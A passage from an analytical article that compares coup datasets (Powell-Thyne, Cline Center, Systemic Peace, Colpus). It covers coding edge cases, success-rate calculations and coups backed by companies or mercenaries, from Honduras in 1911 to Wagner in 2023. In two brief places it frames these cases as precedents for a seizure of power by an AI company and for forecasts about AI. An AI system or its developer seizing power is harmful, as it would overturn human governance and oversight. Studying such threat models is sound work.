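The same copy also has a realized coup on 19 July 1971 and a realized counter-coup on 22 July. These dates match the three days in which communist officers ousted President Jaafar Nimeiri of Sudan. Powell and Thyne's rule gives one failed coup, while the Cline Center records two realized coups. Anyone calculating a success rate from the Cline Center's list should first decide whether to keep the counter-coups.

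### Burkina Faso, 2015

The coup in Burkina Faso lasted almost exactly a week, so its start date matters. On the afternoon of 16 September 2015, the presidential guard seized the interim president, Michel Kafando, and his prime minister during a cabinet meeting. The next morning an officer announced on television that the government no longer existed, and General Gilbert Diendéré took charge. Kafando formally returned to office on 23 September.

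Counting from 16 to 23 September gives seven days, which would seem to make the coup a success under Powell and Thyne's rule, but counting from 17 September gives only six. *Powell-Thyne coup data*, the documentation for a version of the file from 30 September 2015, gives 17 September as the latest date in the data. That entry is almost certainly the Burkina Faso coup, so Powell and Thyne appear to have started counting on the day of the announcement. The Cline Center dates the event to 16 September, but its rule doesn't depend on a count of days.

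A coder also has to decide when Diendéré stopped holding power. The anthropologist Hagberg writes that the coup failed after seven days of resistance and struggle. But regular army units entered the capital on 21 September to disarm the guard, and Diendéré apologized publicly before the week was over. Africa Confidential's *The people take on the putschists* (2015) describes him at the airport on 23 September, surrounded by his guards, welcoming West African leaders who had come to end the crisis. Although his men had agreed to return to barracks, they were still moving around the capital and guarding the state television headquarters.

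The coup is best described as a failure, because soldiers can occupy a television station without governing a country, and Diendéré had lost control of most of the army by the fifth or sixth day. A coder who counted from 16 September until Kafando returned would reach a different result while still following the rule. Powell and Thyne could prevent this by stating whether the week begins with the first arrest or with the claim to power.

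The Marshalls' one-month threshold removes any doubt about Burkina Faso, but a coup that lasted 29 or 30 days would cause the same difficulty.

### Leaders who died in failed coups

The Cline Center's rule should be the easiest of the three to apply when plotters kill the leader, because a dead president has lost the ability to govern. But the Center's coders haven't applied it consistently. The Marshalls list four presidents whom plotters killed in failed coup attempts: Ramat Mohammed of Nigeria in 1976, Marien Ngouabi of Congo in 1977, Ziaur Rahman of Bangladesh in 1981 and Melchior Ndadaye of Burundi in 1993.

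SamuelRiv's copy has rows for all four dates, and each gives the leader's fate as "killed". It lists Burundi as a realized coup, as the definition requires, but the other three as attempted coups, presumably because the government survived and the plotters didn't take over. That is a reasonable definition of failure, but it is Powell and Thyne's, not the one in the Center's codebook. The copy stops at 2019, so the Center may have corrected these rows since.

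### Guinea-Bissau, November 2025

Coders who keep a list up to date have to apply these thresholds to recent events. On 26 November 2025, a day before officials were due to announce the presidential election results, army officers in Guinea-Bissau declared that they had deposed President Umaro Sissoco Embaló. General Horta N'Tam took the oath as transitional president the next day, and Embaló left for Senegal.

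This was more than a plot, so the "conspiracy" label that the Cline Center briefly gave it was wrong. The Center corrected the label in February 2026 and then withdrew the faulty data files. Anyone who still has those files should replace them, because they count a completed takeover as a foiled plot. The Center hasn't explained how the mistake happened.

The Center's definition allowed it to record a realized coup as soon as Embaló lost office. Powell and Thyne's rule required waiting until 3 December, and the Marshalls' rule would have required waiting until 26 December. N'Tam was still in charge on both dates, so all three rules give the same result.

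Some observers doubted that the coup was real. Nigeria's former president Goodluck Jonathan, who was in the country to observe the election, called it a "ceremonial coup", and opposition politicians accused Embaló of arranging it to avoid defeat. If they were right, nobody was trying to unseat the president, and the event would fail Powell and Thyne's test even though soldiers took power openly. A coder would need strong evidence to accept this, since Embaló did lose his office. Still, the overtness rule can't exclude every false case, because a government could stage a visible coup as well as invent a plot.

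### Niger, August 2026

The fighting in Niamey on 29 August 2026 raises the opposite problem, because the soldiers were visible but their aim was uncertain. Gunfire alone doesn't amount to a move to claim power.

In 2021 the attackers' route to the palace made their aim fairly clear, but in 2026 the best evidence of the soldiers' aim was that the fighting spread across the capital and lasted for hours. Soldiers with a complaint about pay or conditions might seize their own base, but they have less reason to fight loyal troops throughout the city. This supports Powell's decision to enter the event as a coup attempt and to call the entry tentative. If it turns out that the soldiers never meant to challenge the junta's leader, Powell should remove the entry.

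Powell could not have recorded a success before 5 September, but could record a failure as soon as the plotters had clearly lost, as they had here. The Cline Center's rules would classify the event as an attempted coup, and the Marshalls' rules would code it as a 2.

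## How far the lists agree, and which to use

The fighting in Niger in August 2026 counts as a failed attempt under all three sets of rules, but scholars can easily agree on a recent event with hours of gunfire in the capital. The best evidence of how often coup lists disagree comes from Powell and Thyne, who compared 14 lists while compiling their own.

### How Powell and Thyne assembled their list

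Powell and Thyne merged the 14 lists into one table of 2,141 possible coups between 1950 and 2006. Many entries lacked a day or a month, and Powell and Thyne matched 882 of these with entries in other lists that had the missing information. That left 1,259 alleged coups to check.

For 377 of these, at least two lists gave the same date and outcome, so Powell and Thyne could easily confirm them from historical documents. That left 882 (the same number by coincidence). They searched newspapers and news archives for these, confirmed only 73, and rejected the other 809.

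Earlier scholars agreed fairly well about the clearest cases. Of the 450 coups that Powell and Thyne confirmed, 84% had matching entries in at least two earlier lists. Powell and Thyne included only about one in twelve of the alleged coups that had no match.

Powell and Thyne then searched major news sources from 1950 to 2010 for coups that all 14 lists had missed. They report finding seven, which would bring the total to 457, but they name ten. Seven of the ten happened between 2008 and 2010, after the merged table ended, so Powell and Thyne may have forgotten to count the three older coups, in the Seychelles (1977), Russia (1991) and Fiji (2000). The total is still probably right, because their regional counts also add up to 457. Their table gives 811 rejections instead of 809, which would explain most of the difference.

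### Why they rejected 809 events

The table below gives Powell and Thyne's reasons for rejecting events. The last column covers the 2007 edition of the Systemic Peace list, with counts worked out from the percentages in their article.

| Reason for rejection | All 14 lists | Systemic Peace list |
|---|---|---|
| **No evidence that it happened** | 171 | 26 |
| **No overt attempt** | 167 | 37 |
| **Rebel or insurgent fighting** | 153 | 20 |
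| **Too little information to identify the event** | 89 | 0 |
| **Seizure of power by the chief executive** | 52 | 12 |
| **Chief executive not the target** | 46 | 6 |
| **Legal attempt to remove the executive** | 45 | 7 |
| **Popular protest** | 43 | 9 |
| **Assassination or assassination attempt** | 25 | 2 |
| **Foreign governments or mercenaries** | 18 | 5 |
| **Total** | 809 | 124 |

The figure of 89 for unidentifiable events is a correction. Powell and Thyne write 139 in their text, but their table gives this category 11.0% of the 809 rejections, which is about 89. The counts for all the reasons add up to 809 only if this one is 89, so 139 must be a misprint.

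Powell and Thyne could reject one of these 89 events without deciding that no coup had happened. Arthur Banks, for example, listed one successful coup in the Dominican Republic in 1961 without a day or month. Other scholars gave three different dates that year, so Powell and Thyne couldn't tell which one he meant. This problem accounts for about four-fifths of the rejections from O'Kane's list and from Finer's. A scholar's list may therefore have a high rejection rate only because it gives years instead of full dates.

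A broad definition does not always lead to many rejections, either. Morris Janowitz allowed any "organized factions" to carry out a coup, yet Powell and Thyne rejected only 18 of his 110 events, or 16%, the lowest share of any list. They rejected 47% of Taylor and Jodice's events and 49% of those on Moreno and colleagues' list for Latin America, which they found included a lot of rebel fighting.

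### How the Systemic Peace list fared

Powell and Thyne checked 434 events from the Systemic Peace list and rejected 124 (29%), most often because they found no overt attempt (37 events). The Marshalls record plots under separate codes. If they coded those 37 events as plots, the two teams agreed about what had happened and disagreed only about whether to list it. Powell and Thyne warn that the rejected events are "false" only by their own definition.

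But differences of definition don't explain every rejection. Powell and Thyne rejected 46 events as rebel fighting, self-coups, popular protests or foreign interventions. *Coup d’État Events, 1946-2015 Codebook* (Marshall and Marshall, 2016) also excludes rebel victories, self-coups, popular uprisings and foreign invasions. If the Marshalls already excluded these in 2007, either the two teams interpreted the events differently or the Marshalls applied their rules inconsistently. Another 26 rejections reflect a disagreement about facts, because Powell and Thyne found no evidence that the events had happened.

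Powell and Thyne give the Marshalls' list an "accuracy" of 79.8%, but this measure is generous. It counts the list as correct whenever it leaves out an event that Powell and Thyne also rejected, so dubious events that other people included raise its score. Someone using the list is more likely to want to know how many of its entries meet Powell and Thyne's definition, which is 310 of 434, or 71%.

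### Lists made from other lists

Events that one team rejects often end up in another team's data. The Cline Center took 66 events from Powell and Thyne's rejects. It also added 47 in February 2026 after examining Colpus, a coup dataset that John Chin, David Carter and Joseph Wright published in 2021.

The Cline Center probably accepts more than the 66 events that Powell and Thyne rejected. Its first release, in 2013, combined the Marshalls' 2007 list with Taylor and Jodice's, Luttwak's and two other datasets. Powell and Thyne had rejected 276 events from Taylor and Jodice's dataset alone. Many of those may have been on the Center's list from the start, though it later removed some events it considered wrongly coded.

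The lists are partly built from one another. Powell and Thyne built theirs partly from the Marshalls' 2007 edition, and the Marshalls took some cases from the Powell-Thyne list in 2011. Both teams also consulted Banks's data. The Cline Center added events from the Powell-Thyne list in 2020.

When two lists agree on an event, then, they don't necessarily provide two independent pieces of evidence, because later scholars may have copied a mistake made decades ago. Powell and Thyne reduced this risk by going back to historical documents, and the Cline Center by requiring two sources for each event, but neither check can detect a coup that nobody reported.

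Ben Hammou (2025) argues in *Sourcing and Bias in the Study of Coups* that the makers of newer datasets haven't tried to describe this reporting bias, let alone correct it. They often look for candidate events in earlier lists and English-language news and pay less attention to regional sources and specialists, so they may undercount coup attempts and plots.

Powell and Thyne's test for bias by period is inconclusive. They found the fewest unverifiable events in the 2000s, as they expected, but the next fewest in the 1950s. They take this as a sign that age hadn't made events much harder to verify. But earlier scholars may have recorded few obscure events from the 1950s, which would also explain why Powell and Thyne found so few they couldn't verify.

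Powell and Thyne searched the news and found only three coups before 2007 that all 14 lists had missed. They relied heavily on the *New York Times* and *Keesing's*, and the Marshalls had also used *Keesing's*, so this is weaker evidence that the lists were nearly complete than it would be if the sources had been entirely new.

### Colpus and what the plotters wanted

The Powell-Thyne list can give the same code to a coup that replaces a general with his deputy and a coup that abolishes a monarchy. *The Varieties of Coups D'état* (Chin, Carter and Wright, 2021) introduced the Colpus dataset to separate such cases. Colpus records who led each coup, what the leaders wanted and how they were connected to the ruling regime.

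They mainly distinguish reshuffling coups from regime-change coups. In a reshuffling coup, the plotters replace the leader but keep the same ruling group in power, as when officers in Argentina replaced one military ruler with another in 1970. In a regime-change coup, the plotters also replace the group from which leaders come, as when soldiers overthrew President Dawda Jawara of the Gambia in 1994.

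Failed coups are harder to classify, because the coder has to decide what the plotters would have done if they had won. Carter and Wright had already worked on this problem for *Terrorism and the Fate of Dictators*. For each failed attempt, the compilers recorded whether the main plotters were junior officers, relatives of the leader, members of his ethnic group or people from outside the elite. They then judged what the plotters would have done, and they describe that judgment as subjective.

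The compilers classify two failed coups in Haiti differently. They count Colonel Cayard's shelling of the palace in 1970 as attempted regime change, because he came from a sidelined branch of the forces and would probably have excluded the Duvalier family from power. In April 1989, four officers kidnapped the military ruler, Prosper Avril, and drove him to the airport to deport him. His guards rescued him, and the attempt collapsed when another general refused the plotters' offer of the presidency. The compilers classify this as a failed reshuffling coup, which seems right, since the plotters wanted to replace one general with another.

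The compilers also flag an attempt as possibly staged by the leader when he is the only source of evidence for it and his opponents accuse him of arranging it to get rid of rivals. Researchers can then run their analysis with and without these events.

Other scholars classify coups by the rank of their leaders. *Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy* (Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz, 2021) distinguishes coups "from above", by leading officers, from coups "from below", by officers of low or middle rank. *Coup leaders* (Eschenauer-Engler and Herre, 2023) covers 474 coups between 1950 and 2020 and divides their leaders into civilians and junior, mid-ranking and senior officers. It finds that a country's chances of becoming democratic depend on the leader's rank after both successful and failed coups.

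Plotters' rank is related to their aims but doesn't determine them. Senior officers change the regime when they overthrow a king, and the Haitian plotters of 1989 included lieutenant colonels who apparently wanted to preserve the existing regime.

### Calculating a success rate

To find out how often coups succeed, one divides the successes by the attempts. The answer depends on what counts as each.

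| List | Successful or realized | Failed attempts | Conspiracies | Success rate without conspiracies | Success rate with conspiracies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Powell-Thyne, 1950–2010** | 227 | 230 | Not listed | 49.7% | – |
| **Cline Center, 1945–2023 (version 2.1.3)** | 443 | 352 | 205 | 55.7% | 44.3% |
| **Cline Center, 1945–early 2026 (version 2.2.2)** | 472 | 408 | 281 | 53.6% | 40.7% |

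Powell and Thyne recorded 457 coup attempts, of which 227 (49.7%) succeeded. The Cline Center now lists 472 realized coups and 408 failed attempts, a success rate of 53.6%. Including its 281 conspiracies in the denominator lowers that rate to 40.7%. This 12.9-point drop is about three times the 3.9-point difference between the two lists.

Both Cline Center figures are legitimate, but they measure different things. The 53.6% figure estimates how often plotters succeed once they act. The 40.7% figure is the share of all recorded coups and plots that removed or displaced their target, so it also depends on how many plots the police discover and how many the government invents.

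The lists also cover different periods, but this probably explains little of the gap between 49.7% and 53.6%. The success rate on the Powell-Thyne list was still about half in May 2024, after more than a decade of updates. Timoneda, a political scientist who used Colpus, also reports that about half of all coup attempts since 1946 have failed.

The definition of success is a more likely cause of the Cline Center's higher success rate. The Center counts a coup as realized even if the old leader returns two days later. To match Powell and Thyne's rate, it would have to reclassify about 35 realized coups as failures. It also includes self-coups, which usually succeed, and dissident coups, which usually fail.

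Success rates can also change as researchers fill gaps in the record. Scholars seldom overlook a change of president, so the missing events they find are mostly failures. Only about a third of the attempts that the Cline Center added between the two versions in the table succeeded. Published success rates are therefore probably too high.

An overall rate also doesn't show differences between regions and periods. Powell and Thyne found success rates of 56% in Asia, 52% in Africa, 48% in the Americas and 46% in the Middle East. Europe's 33% means little because it comes from only 12 attempts, 4 of which succeeded.

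They also noticed that 12 of the 18 attempts since 2003 had succeeded. If the true odds were even, chance alone would produce at least 12 successes in 18 attempts about one time in eight, so the apparent sharp rise may be due to chance. Any forecast that uses a success rate, including a forecast about AI, should give the number of events the rate is based on.

### Findings that depend on the type of coup

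Many scholars think dictators protect themselves from coups by setting up parties and legislatures. These give powerful people regular meetings where they can watch the dictator, bargain with him and coordinate against him if he breaks a promise, so they have less need to overthrow him.

In *Political institutions and coups in dictatorships*, Kim and Sudduth (2021) argue that this should work only for people who already belong to the ruling group. An officer who wants to abolish the monarchy can't do so through the king's legislature. He may even resent the legislature for giving money and influence to people already better placed than he is.

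They tested this on 118 authoritarian countries between 1946 and 2010, using data shared by Chin, Carter and Wright. Of 310 coup attempts, 117 were reshuffling coups and 193 were regime-change coups. The table gives some of their estimates, with standard errors in parentheses. A negative number means a lower risk of a coup attempt in a given year. As a rough guide, the true value should lie within two standard errors of the estimate.

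| Factor | All coup attempts | Reshuffling coups | Regime-change coups |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A party supports the regime** | −0.35 (0.16) | −0.81 (0.21) | −0.21 (0.20) |
| **A legislature exists** | −0.14 (0.18) | −0.56 (0.20) | 0.05 (0.26) |
| **The leader came from the military** | 0.51 (0.16) | 1.71 (0.32) | −0.06 (0.18) |
| **Income per person (logarithm)** | −0.23 (0.09) | −0.11 (0.13) | −0.34 (0.11) |

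A researcher who combined all the attempts would conclude that parties slightly reduce the risk of a coup and that legislatures make no clear difference. With the types separated, both seem to reduce reshuffling coups. Kim and Sudduth calculate that having a party cuts the yearly risk of a reshuffling attempt from 3.9% to 1.9%. They find no clear effect on regime-change coups. The pattern remains when they count only successful coups, which is reassuring because coders don't have to guess what successful plotters would have done.

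The evidence that the effects differ between the two types is moderate. A clear effect in one column and an unclear effect in the next don't prove a difference. If we treat the estimates as independent, the gap between them is about 2.1 standard errors for parties and 1.9 for legislatures.

Kim and Sudduth also go too far when they call the effect on regime-change coups negligible. They set the threshold for a meaningful effect at 80% of the average yearly risk, which is 4.2%. Under that standard, a party that halved the risk of a regime-change coup would count as having a negligible effect. Their estimate is compatible with effects ranging from about 45% lower odds of such a coup to 20% higher odds. A safer reading is that they found good evidence that parties protect against reshuffling coups but couldn't tell whether they protect against regime-change coups.

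The same caution applies to poverty. Chin and colleagues report that it predicts only regime-change coups, and Kim and Sudduth's estimates for income show a similar pattern. But the two estimates in the table differ by only about 1.4 standard errors, and both teams relied on the same coding, so their findings don't independently confirm each other.

The clearest difference is for military rulers. Their odds of facing a reshuffling attempt are more than five times those of civilian dictators, but their odds of facing a regime-change attempt are about the same. When all coups are combined, their odds are about 1.7 times as high, which understates the difference for reshuffling attempts and overstates it for regime-change attempts.

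The economist Meyersson finds that coups against elected governments can affect development very differently from coups in autocracies, where a coup may be the usual way of changing leaders. A researcher who ignored this difference would get a misleading average even from a perfect list of coups.

### Findings that depend on the list

The *Online Appendix for The Rush to Personalize* helps show how much the choice of dataset matters, because it reports the same analyses with both the Powell-Thyne list and Colpus. The study is about whether dictators gather more power into their own hands after surviving a coup.

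With Colpus, the study has 176 observations that include a failed coup, 27% more than the 139 from the Powell-Thyne list. Most of its conclusions are the same. With either list, dictators who survive a coup purge the military, take control of appointments to high office and choose officers for their loyalty.

The two lists give compatible estimates of whether dictators create paramilitary forces after a failed coup. With Colpus, there is weak evidence that they do (an estimate of 0.067, with a standard error of 0.040). With the Powell-Thyne list, the estimate is 0.037, with a standard error of 0.030, and isn't statistically significant. The estimates are well within each other's margin of error, and both are compatible with a small effect, so it would be wrong to report that one list shows an effect and the other shows none.

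The estimated effect on military purges is about twice as large with Colpus (0.160) as with Powell and Thyne's list (0.076). This gap could also be due to chance, and the two analyses don't use exactly the same observations. So the choice of list seems to affect the size of an estimate more than its direction, at least for this question. But the two lists are fairly similar, and a comparison with the Cline Center's much broader list could easily give a different result.

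### Choosing a list

The Powell-Thyne list is the best starting point for research on why soldiers and officials turn against a leader, or on how often they succeed. It has a clear rule about who can carry out a coup, and it leaves out plots. Powell archives earlier versions, so researchers can cite the exact file they used and others can repeat the analysis after the promised revisions.

The Cline Center list is better for studying attacks on legislatures and courts, self-coups, or seizures of power by outsiders. Its users should choose the types of coup before looking at the results, because different combinations of types and outcomes can produce almost any success rate. They also need a rule for events with several labels, and should normally leave out conspiracies unless they are studying plots.

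The Systemic Peace list is useful for studying what happens after a coup, because it records deaths and flags successful coups that led to a collapse of democracy or of central authority. Its one-month threshold also suits that purpose. It is a poor choice for studying very small countries or events after 2021.

Colpus is the right choice when a theory depends on what the plotters wanted, as theories about parties and legislatures do. Eschenauer-Engler and Herre's data suit questions about military rank. If neither aims nor rank matters to the question, the judgments needed to code them only add a source of error.

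Some questions need a different kind of dataset. Powell and Thyne recommend Archigos, a dataset of political leaders, for studying all irregular changes of leader, and Banks's data for studying protests and riots. Researchers who combine data on coups and civil wars should check for duplicates, because the Uppsala/PRIO conflict data includes some coups, and Powell and Thyne found four in the Correlates of War data on internal conflicts.

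### Reporting a result under more than one list

A researcher should choose the primary list to suit the research question, then repeat the analysis with at least one other. Both analyses should cover the same countries and years, because a difference in coverage may otherwise look like a disagreement about coups. The three main lists overlap from 1950 to 2021 for countries with more than 500,000 people.

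The next step is to match the events. Exact dates aren't enough, because two teams may date the same coup a day or more apart or divide one crisis differently. In Congo-Brazzaville, soldiers ousted President Alphonse Massemba-Débat on 3 August 1968 and reinstated him a day later. At the end of the month, fighting broke out between the army and a paramilitary force loyal to him, and on 4 September the officer Marien Ngouabi announced that the president had resigned. Powell and Thyne list two coups, dated 3 and 30 August, while *Terrorism and the Fate of Dictators* treats them as one, dated 4 September, so matching only identical dates would produce three separate events.

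Researchers should then publish the results side by side, with the number of events and the margin of error for each. If the results differ substantially, researchers should identify the events that appear on only one list and sort them by why the lists disagree. Some events, such as a rebel offensive, are on one list because it defines coups differently, and readers can decide whether they belong in the study. If the event is a coup that nobody else can verify, the evidence is in question, and researchers should check the original reports before using it.

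## Companies and hired soldiers in past seizures of power

Soldiers, officials and rebels carried out most of the events in the three datasets. In a few cases, a businessman paid for the attack or a commander of hired soldiers led it. These cases are the closest precedents for a takeover by an AI company, and they are harder to classify under the datasets' definitions than an ordinary military coup.

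### How the lists treat mercenaries

None of the three definitions mentions mercenaries, although the African Union's charter does. Powell and Thyne come closest to a rule by grouping mercenaries with foreign governments when they explain why they rejected some events as coups. The codebook column for this category is called "invasion" and covers attempts by "an external force". They allow foreigners only a supporting role, so a colonel can carry out a coup with hired foreign gunmen, but the gunmen can't carry one out alone. Mercenaries who are citizens of the country they attack aren't external, so a coder would probably reject their attack as a rebellion instead.

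The Marshalls exclude an overthrow by "invading foreign forces". In practice they seem to mean foreign armies, though the phrase could also describe a landing by foreign mercenaries. All eight invasions in their codebook involve a government's troops, and Marshall's older table for Africa names a mercenary as the leader of an attempted coup.

The Cline Center's dataset has no coup type for mercenaries, and its foreign-backed type requires a foreign power behind the event. Events involving privately hired soldiers therefore have to be classified as "dissident" or "other". The labels vary in SamuelRiv's copy of the data.

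On 16 January 1977, mercenaries under the Frenchman Bob Denard flew into Benin, fought for a few hours and left. The copy lists an attempted coup on that date with the labels "dissident" and "resign", although the president didn't resign. On 25 November 1981, mercenaries under Mike Hoare fought at the airport in the Seychelles and escaped on a hijacked airliner. The entry for that date has the labels "dissident" and "foreign", which fit better, since South African officials had helped arm Hoare's men.

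A researcher can't find these events by filtering on the type of coup, and the leaders' names don't always help. Marshall's table lists the leader of the Benin attack as "unspecified", but Denard later received a five-year suspended sentence for his part in it, according to Weinberg (1995), in *The overwhelming self belief of Denard*.

### Honduras, 1911

In 1910 Samuel Zemurray, the American owner of the Cuyamel Fruit Company, grew bananas in Honduras, where he had tax privileges. He expected to lose them because the US State Department was arranging a loan to Honduras that would have given American bankers control over its customs revenue. He backed Manuel Bonilla, an exiled former president, and paid for a ship and weapons. Lee Christmas, an American mercenary, commanded much of the fighting.

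Bonilla's force captured the port of La Ceiba in January 1911. American officials then hosted peace talks, and President Miguel Dávila gave way to a provisional president. Bonilla won the election that followed, and his government granted Zemurray generous concessions.

All three datasets start decades after Bonilla's landing, so how they would code it has to be inferred from their rules. Powell and Thyne's rule would exclude it as a rebellion, because Bonilla no longer held office and the men who landed with him didn't serve the Honduran state. A coder would have to check whether any serving officers had joined the plan from the beginning.

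Bonilla's revolt would be a realized coup under the Cline Center's rules, because Dávila lost power. It could be a dissident coup, since that type includes former leaders such as Bonilla, or a rebel coup, since an organized force fought the government for weeks. The foreign-backed label is doubtful because Zemurray was a private citizen pursuing a plan that the U.S. government opposed, although American mediation later helped Bonilla.

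Bonilla would probably count as a member of the political elite under the Marshalls' definition, but they would likely call this a rebel victory, as they do with Bolivia in 1952.

Zemurray would hardly appear in these entries. Powell and Thyne don't record leaders, the Marshalls would name Bonilla, and the Cline Center classifies events by who started them but doesn't distinguish the person who paid from the person who commanded. A dataset can therefore include a coup that a company paid for without showing that a company was involved.

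### The Comoros, 1975 to 1995

The Comoros, a group of islands off East Africa, became independent from France in July 1975. In August, a coalition of six parties overthrew the government "with the aid of foreign mercenaries", according to the Center for Systemic Peace's *Comoros*, a history of the country's political regime. Mercenaries were involved in several later changes of power. In May 1978, about 50 mercenaries under Bob Denard ousted President Ali Soilih, and Ahmed Abdallah, the man overthrown in 1975, returned to power.

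Denard came back in 1995. On 28 September he and his men captured President Said Mohamed Djohar with the help of disaffected Comorian troops, and a Comorian captain, Ayouba Combo, became head of a military committee. French troops landed on 4 October, and Denard surrendered the next day.

Marshall's table has an entry for this event, dated 27 September. It codes the outcome as 2 (a failed attempt), lists the leader as "Bob Denard (mercenary)", and records three deaths. The Center for Systemic Peace's history of the country also calls it a failed coup but dates it to 16 September, which must be a mistake.

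The same table names Said Atthoumani, who headed the new government, as the leader of the successful coup of 1978. This probably follows from a rule in the Marshalls' codebook, which is to enter the new chief executive if nobody has clearly identified the leader of a successful coup. Anyone who searches this column for mercenaries will find Denard's failure in 1995 but not his success in 1978, and could wrongly conclude that coups led by mercenaries always fail.

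SamuelRiv's copy of the Cline Center's data lists a realized coup on 29 September 1995, almost certainly Denard's. It records that the leader was jailed but gives no type of coup. The Center may have filled in the type since, because it added information about the perpetrators of 46 events in December 2022. The coup counts as realized under the Center's definition because Djohar could no longer govern.

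The copy also has a second realized coup on 5 October, labeled "foreign" and "counter". The entry fits the French intervention, but "counter" is an odd label, because French soldiers carried it out rather than members of the old regime, and Djohar didn't get his job back. His prime minister, Caabi el Yachroutou, declared himself interim president, and he and Djohar named rival governments.

Powell and Thyne's rule does not clearly settle this case, because Comorian soldiers took part. If Denard led and the soldiers helped him, the coder should reject the event as an external attack. If Captain Combo led and had hired Denard, it is a coup attempt. Rejecting it seems right, because Denard planned the operation and brought the force that made it possible.

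A coder who included the event should count it as a failure because, although 28 September to 5 October is a week, the French had landed by the sixth day. Marshall also coded it as a failure in his older table, which used a one-week threshold instead of the month he and Donna Marshall adopted later.

### Equatorial Guinea, 2004

A 2004 plot aimed to replace President Teodoro Obiang of Equatorial Guinea, a small oil producer in Central Africa, with Severo Moto, an opposition politician living in Spain. On 7 March, police in Zimbabwe seized a Boeing 727 at Harare airport with more than 60 men on board, many of them former soldiers in South African units. Simon Mann, a former British officer, was there to collect weapons. The authorities in Equatorial Guinea then arrested an advance party led by the South African Nick du Toit.

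Private investors had put money into the plot. Mark Thatcher, the son of the former British prime minister, pleaded guilty in South Africa to helping finance a helicopter, though he denied knowing what it was for. Mann later testified that the Spanish and South African governments had approved of the plan. Both governments denied this.

The two lists with entries for the 2004 case in Equatorial Guinea classify it differently. SamuelRiv's copy of the Cline Center data codes it as a conspiracy by dissidents, while Marshall's table lists it as an attempted coup led by Moto, Mann and du Toit, with no deaths.

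Both codes are defensible, but "conspiracy" is the better one. The Cline Center's 2022 statement requires action "against a target" for an attempt, and nobody had moved against Obiang. The men on the plane hadn't even collected their weapons. The case for "attempt" is that the plotters had done more than plan, because the plane had left South Africa and du Toit's men were already in the capital. It is harder to explain why the Marshalls didn't use their own code for discovered plots.

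Powell and Thyne's rule would exclude the event, both because the attack never became overt and because no serving soldier or official of Equatorial Guinea is known to have led it.

"Dissident" is a strange label for Mann and du Toit because they were hired for the job and, unlike Moto, had no grievance against Obiang. The label fits if Moto started the plot. If the investors started it and used Moto to make it look respectable, the label fits only because the type also includes civilians and business owners.

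### Russia, June 2023

The Wagner Group was a Russian mercenary company that fought in Ukraine, Syria and several African countries. Its head, Yevgeny Prigozhin, had quarreled for months with Defense Minister Sergei Shoigu and Valery Gerasimov, the chief of the general staff. The ministry then ordered members of private military companies to sign contracts with it by 1 July 2023.

On 23 June, Prigozhin's men crossed from Ukraine into Russia. They captured the headquarters of the Southern Military District in Rostov-on-Don, and some got as far as Kolomna, about 120 kilometers from Moscow, according to *Prigozhin's Mutiny by the Hour* (Pir-Budagyan, 2023). They also shot down several Russian military aircraft. On 24 June, Prigozhin accepted a deal to call off the march and move his fighters to Belarus. He died in a plane crash two months later.

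#### A coup attempt, a mutiny or a rebellion

The Intercept (2023) reported that Prigozhin called the action a "march of justice" and denied it was a coup. According to the Freeman Spogli Institute's *Understanding Prigozhin’s Mutiny and What Is — and Isn’t — Happening in Russia*, he demanded the defense minister's resignation. CEPA, a research group in Washington, argues that he wanted to renegotiate Wagner's terms with Putin and the ministry and never meant to topple the regime.

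Dwyer (2023), in *What Global Mutiny Trends Can Teach Us About Russia After Prigozhin's Uprising*, also calls Wagner's uprising a mutiny and says it shared many traits with mutinies elsewhere. In her view, mutineers use force to make their leaders talk to them when the normal channels have failed. A Polish article, *Bunt Grupy Wagnera jako forma komunikacji taktycznej* (2025), applies this theory to Wagner, citing its capture of important sites, heavy use of social media and avoidance of escalation. The last point is weak because Wagner shot down aircraft. But Prigozhin did call off the advance while his column was still moving, which is easier to understand if he was bargaining.

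One reason to call it a coup attempt is a promise, made during the march, that Russia would soon have a new president. War on the Rocks' *When Failed Coups Strengthen Leaders* cites this promise and describes the event as a hybrid of mutiny, coup and rebellion. It argues that power in Russia is so concentrated in the presidency that any attack on the system can be analyzed as a coup attempt.

This is reasonable for the article's main question, how Putin would respond. It doesn't work as a coding rule, because it would count every armed protest against a minister in a highly centralized country as an attack on the president.

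The Uppsala Conflict Data Program's *Russia (Soviet Union): Government* states that Wagner "attempted a coup", but names Shoigu and Gerasimov as the people Wagner tried to unseat. Those two statements conflict under Powell and Thyne's definition. The program also records Wagner's action as part of an armed conflict over the Russian government, which is closer to treating it as a rebellion.

The Forking Paths' *Why the Russian Coup Plot Failed* assumes that Prigozhin was attempting a coup and says it failed for lack of defections. Generals and politicians back a coup when they expect it to win, and Prigozhin stopped before any of them had reason to expect that. This explains well why he couldn't have taken power, but it doesn't show that he wanted to.

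#### Was the president the target?

Prigozhin's own statements are poor evidence of his aims, because he had reason to deny wanting the president's job during the march and even more reason after it failed. His demands, which are better evidence, concerned the two military leaders. CSIS's *Prigozhin's Uprising* (2023), the transcript of a discussion held two days after the march, also describes the apparent target as the leadership of the armed forces and the defense ministry.

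If Putin had given in and dismissed both men, he would have been humiliated but still president, much like Frondizi in Argentina in 1959. Powell and Thyne's rule would therefore exclude the march unless new evidence showed a plan to remove Putin.

Prigozhin's march could count as an attempted coup under the Cline Center's rules, because an armed column two hours' drive from Moscow was a credible threat. A coder would still have to show that he meant to displace the top of the executive branch. The march would probably not qualify under the Marshalls' definition, which requires a seizure of executive office.

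#### Did Wagner belong to the state?

Russian military intelligence founded Wagner in 2014, according to The Russia Program's *After Prigozhin*. After the march, Putin said that the state had fully funded the company, paying it more than 86 billion rubles in a year. Wagner also used Russian heavy weapons when it fought in Russia's war.

But Prigozhin held no rank or office, and Russian law didn't provide for private military companies. The ministry's deadline for his fighters to sign contracts is the best evidence that they were outsiders. The ministry would have had no reason to demand contracts from men already under its command, and the fighters marched partly to avoid signing.

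Giustozzi and Lewis, in *Did Wagner Group prove an effective tool for Russian foreign policy?*, describe Wagner's relationship with the Russian state as an informal public-private partnership. They add that the mutiny showed conclusively that Wagner was not just a front for military intelligence. The mutiny does not prove this, because units of a regular army also mutiny.

Calling the march a mutiny treats Wagner as a disobedient part of the armed forces, while calling it a rebellion suggests an outside group at war with the state. Powell and Thyne exclude both, so a coder using their list doesn't have to decide which it was. Wagner's status would have mattered only if Putin had been the target. The march would then have been a coup attempt if Wagner was part of the armed forces and a rebellion if it wasn't, unless a serving general had joined in. General Sergei Surovikin reportedly knew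 of the plan beforehand and later lost his command, but knowing about it doesn't mean he took part.

### Elon Musk and the US government, 2025

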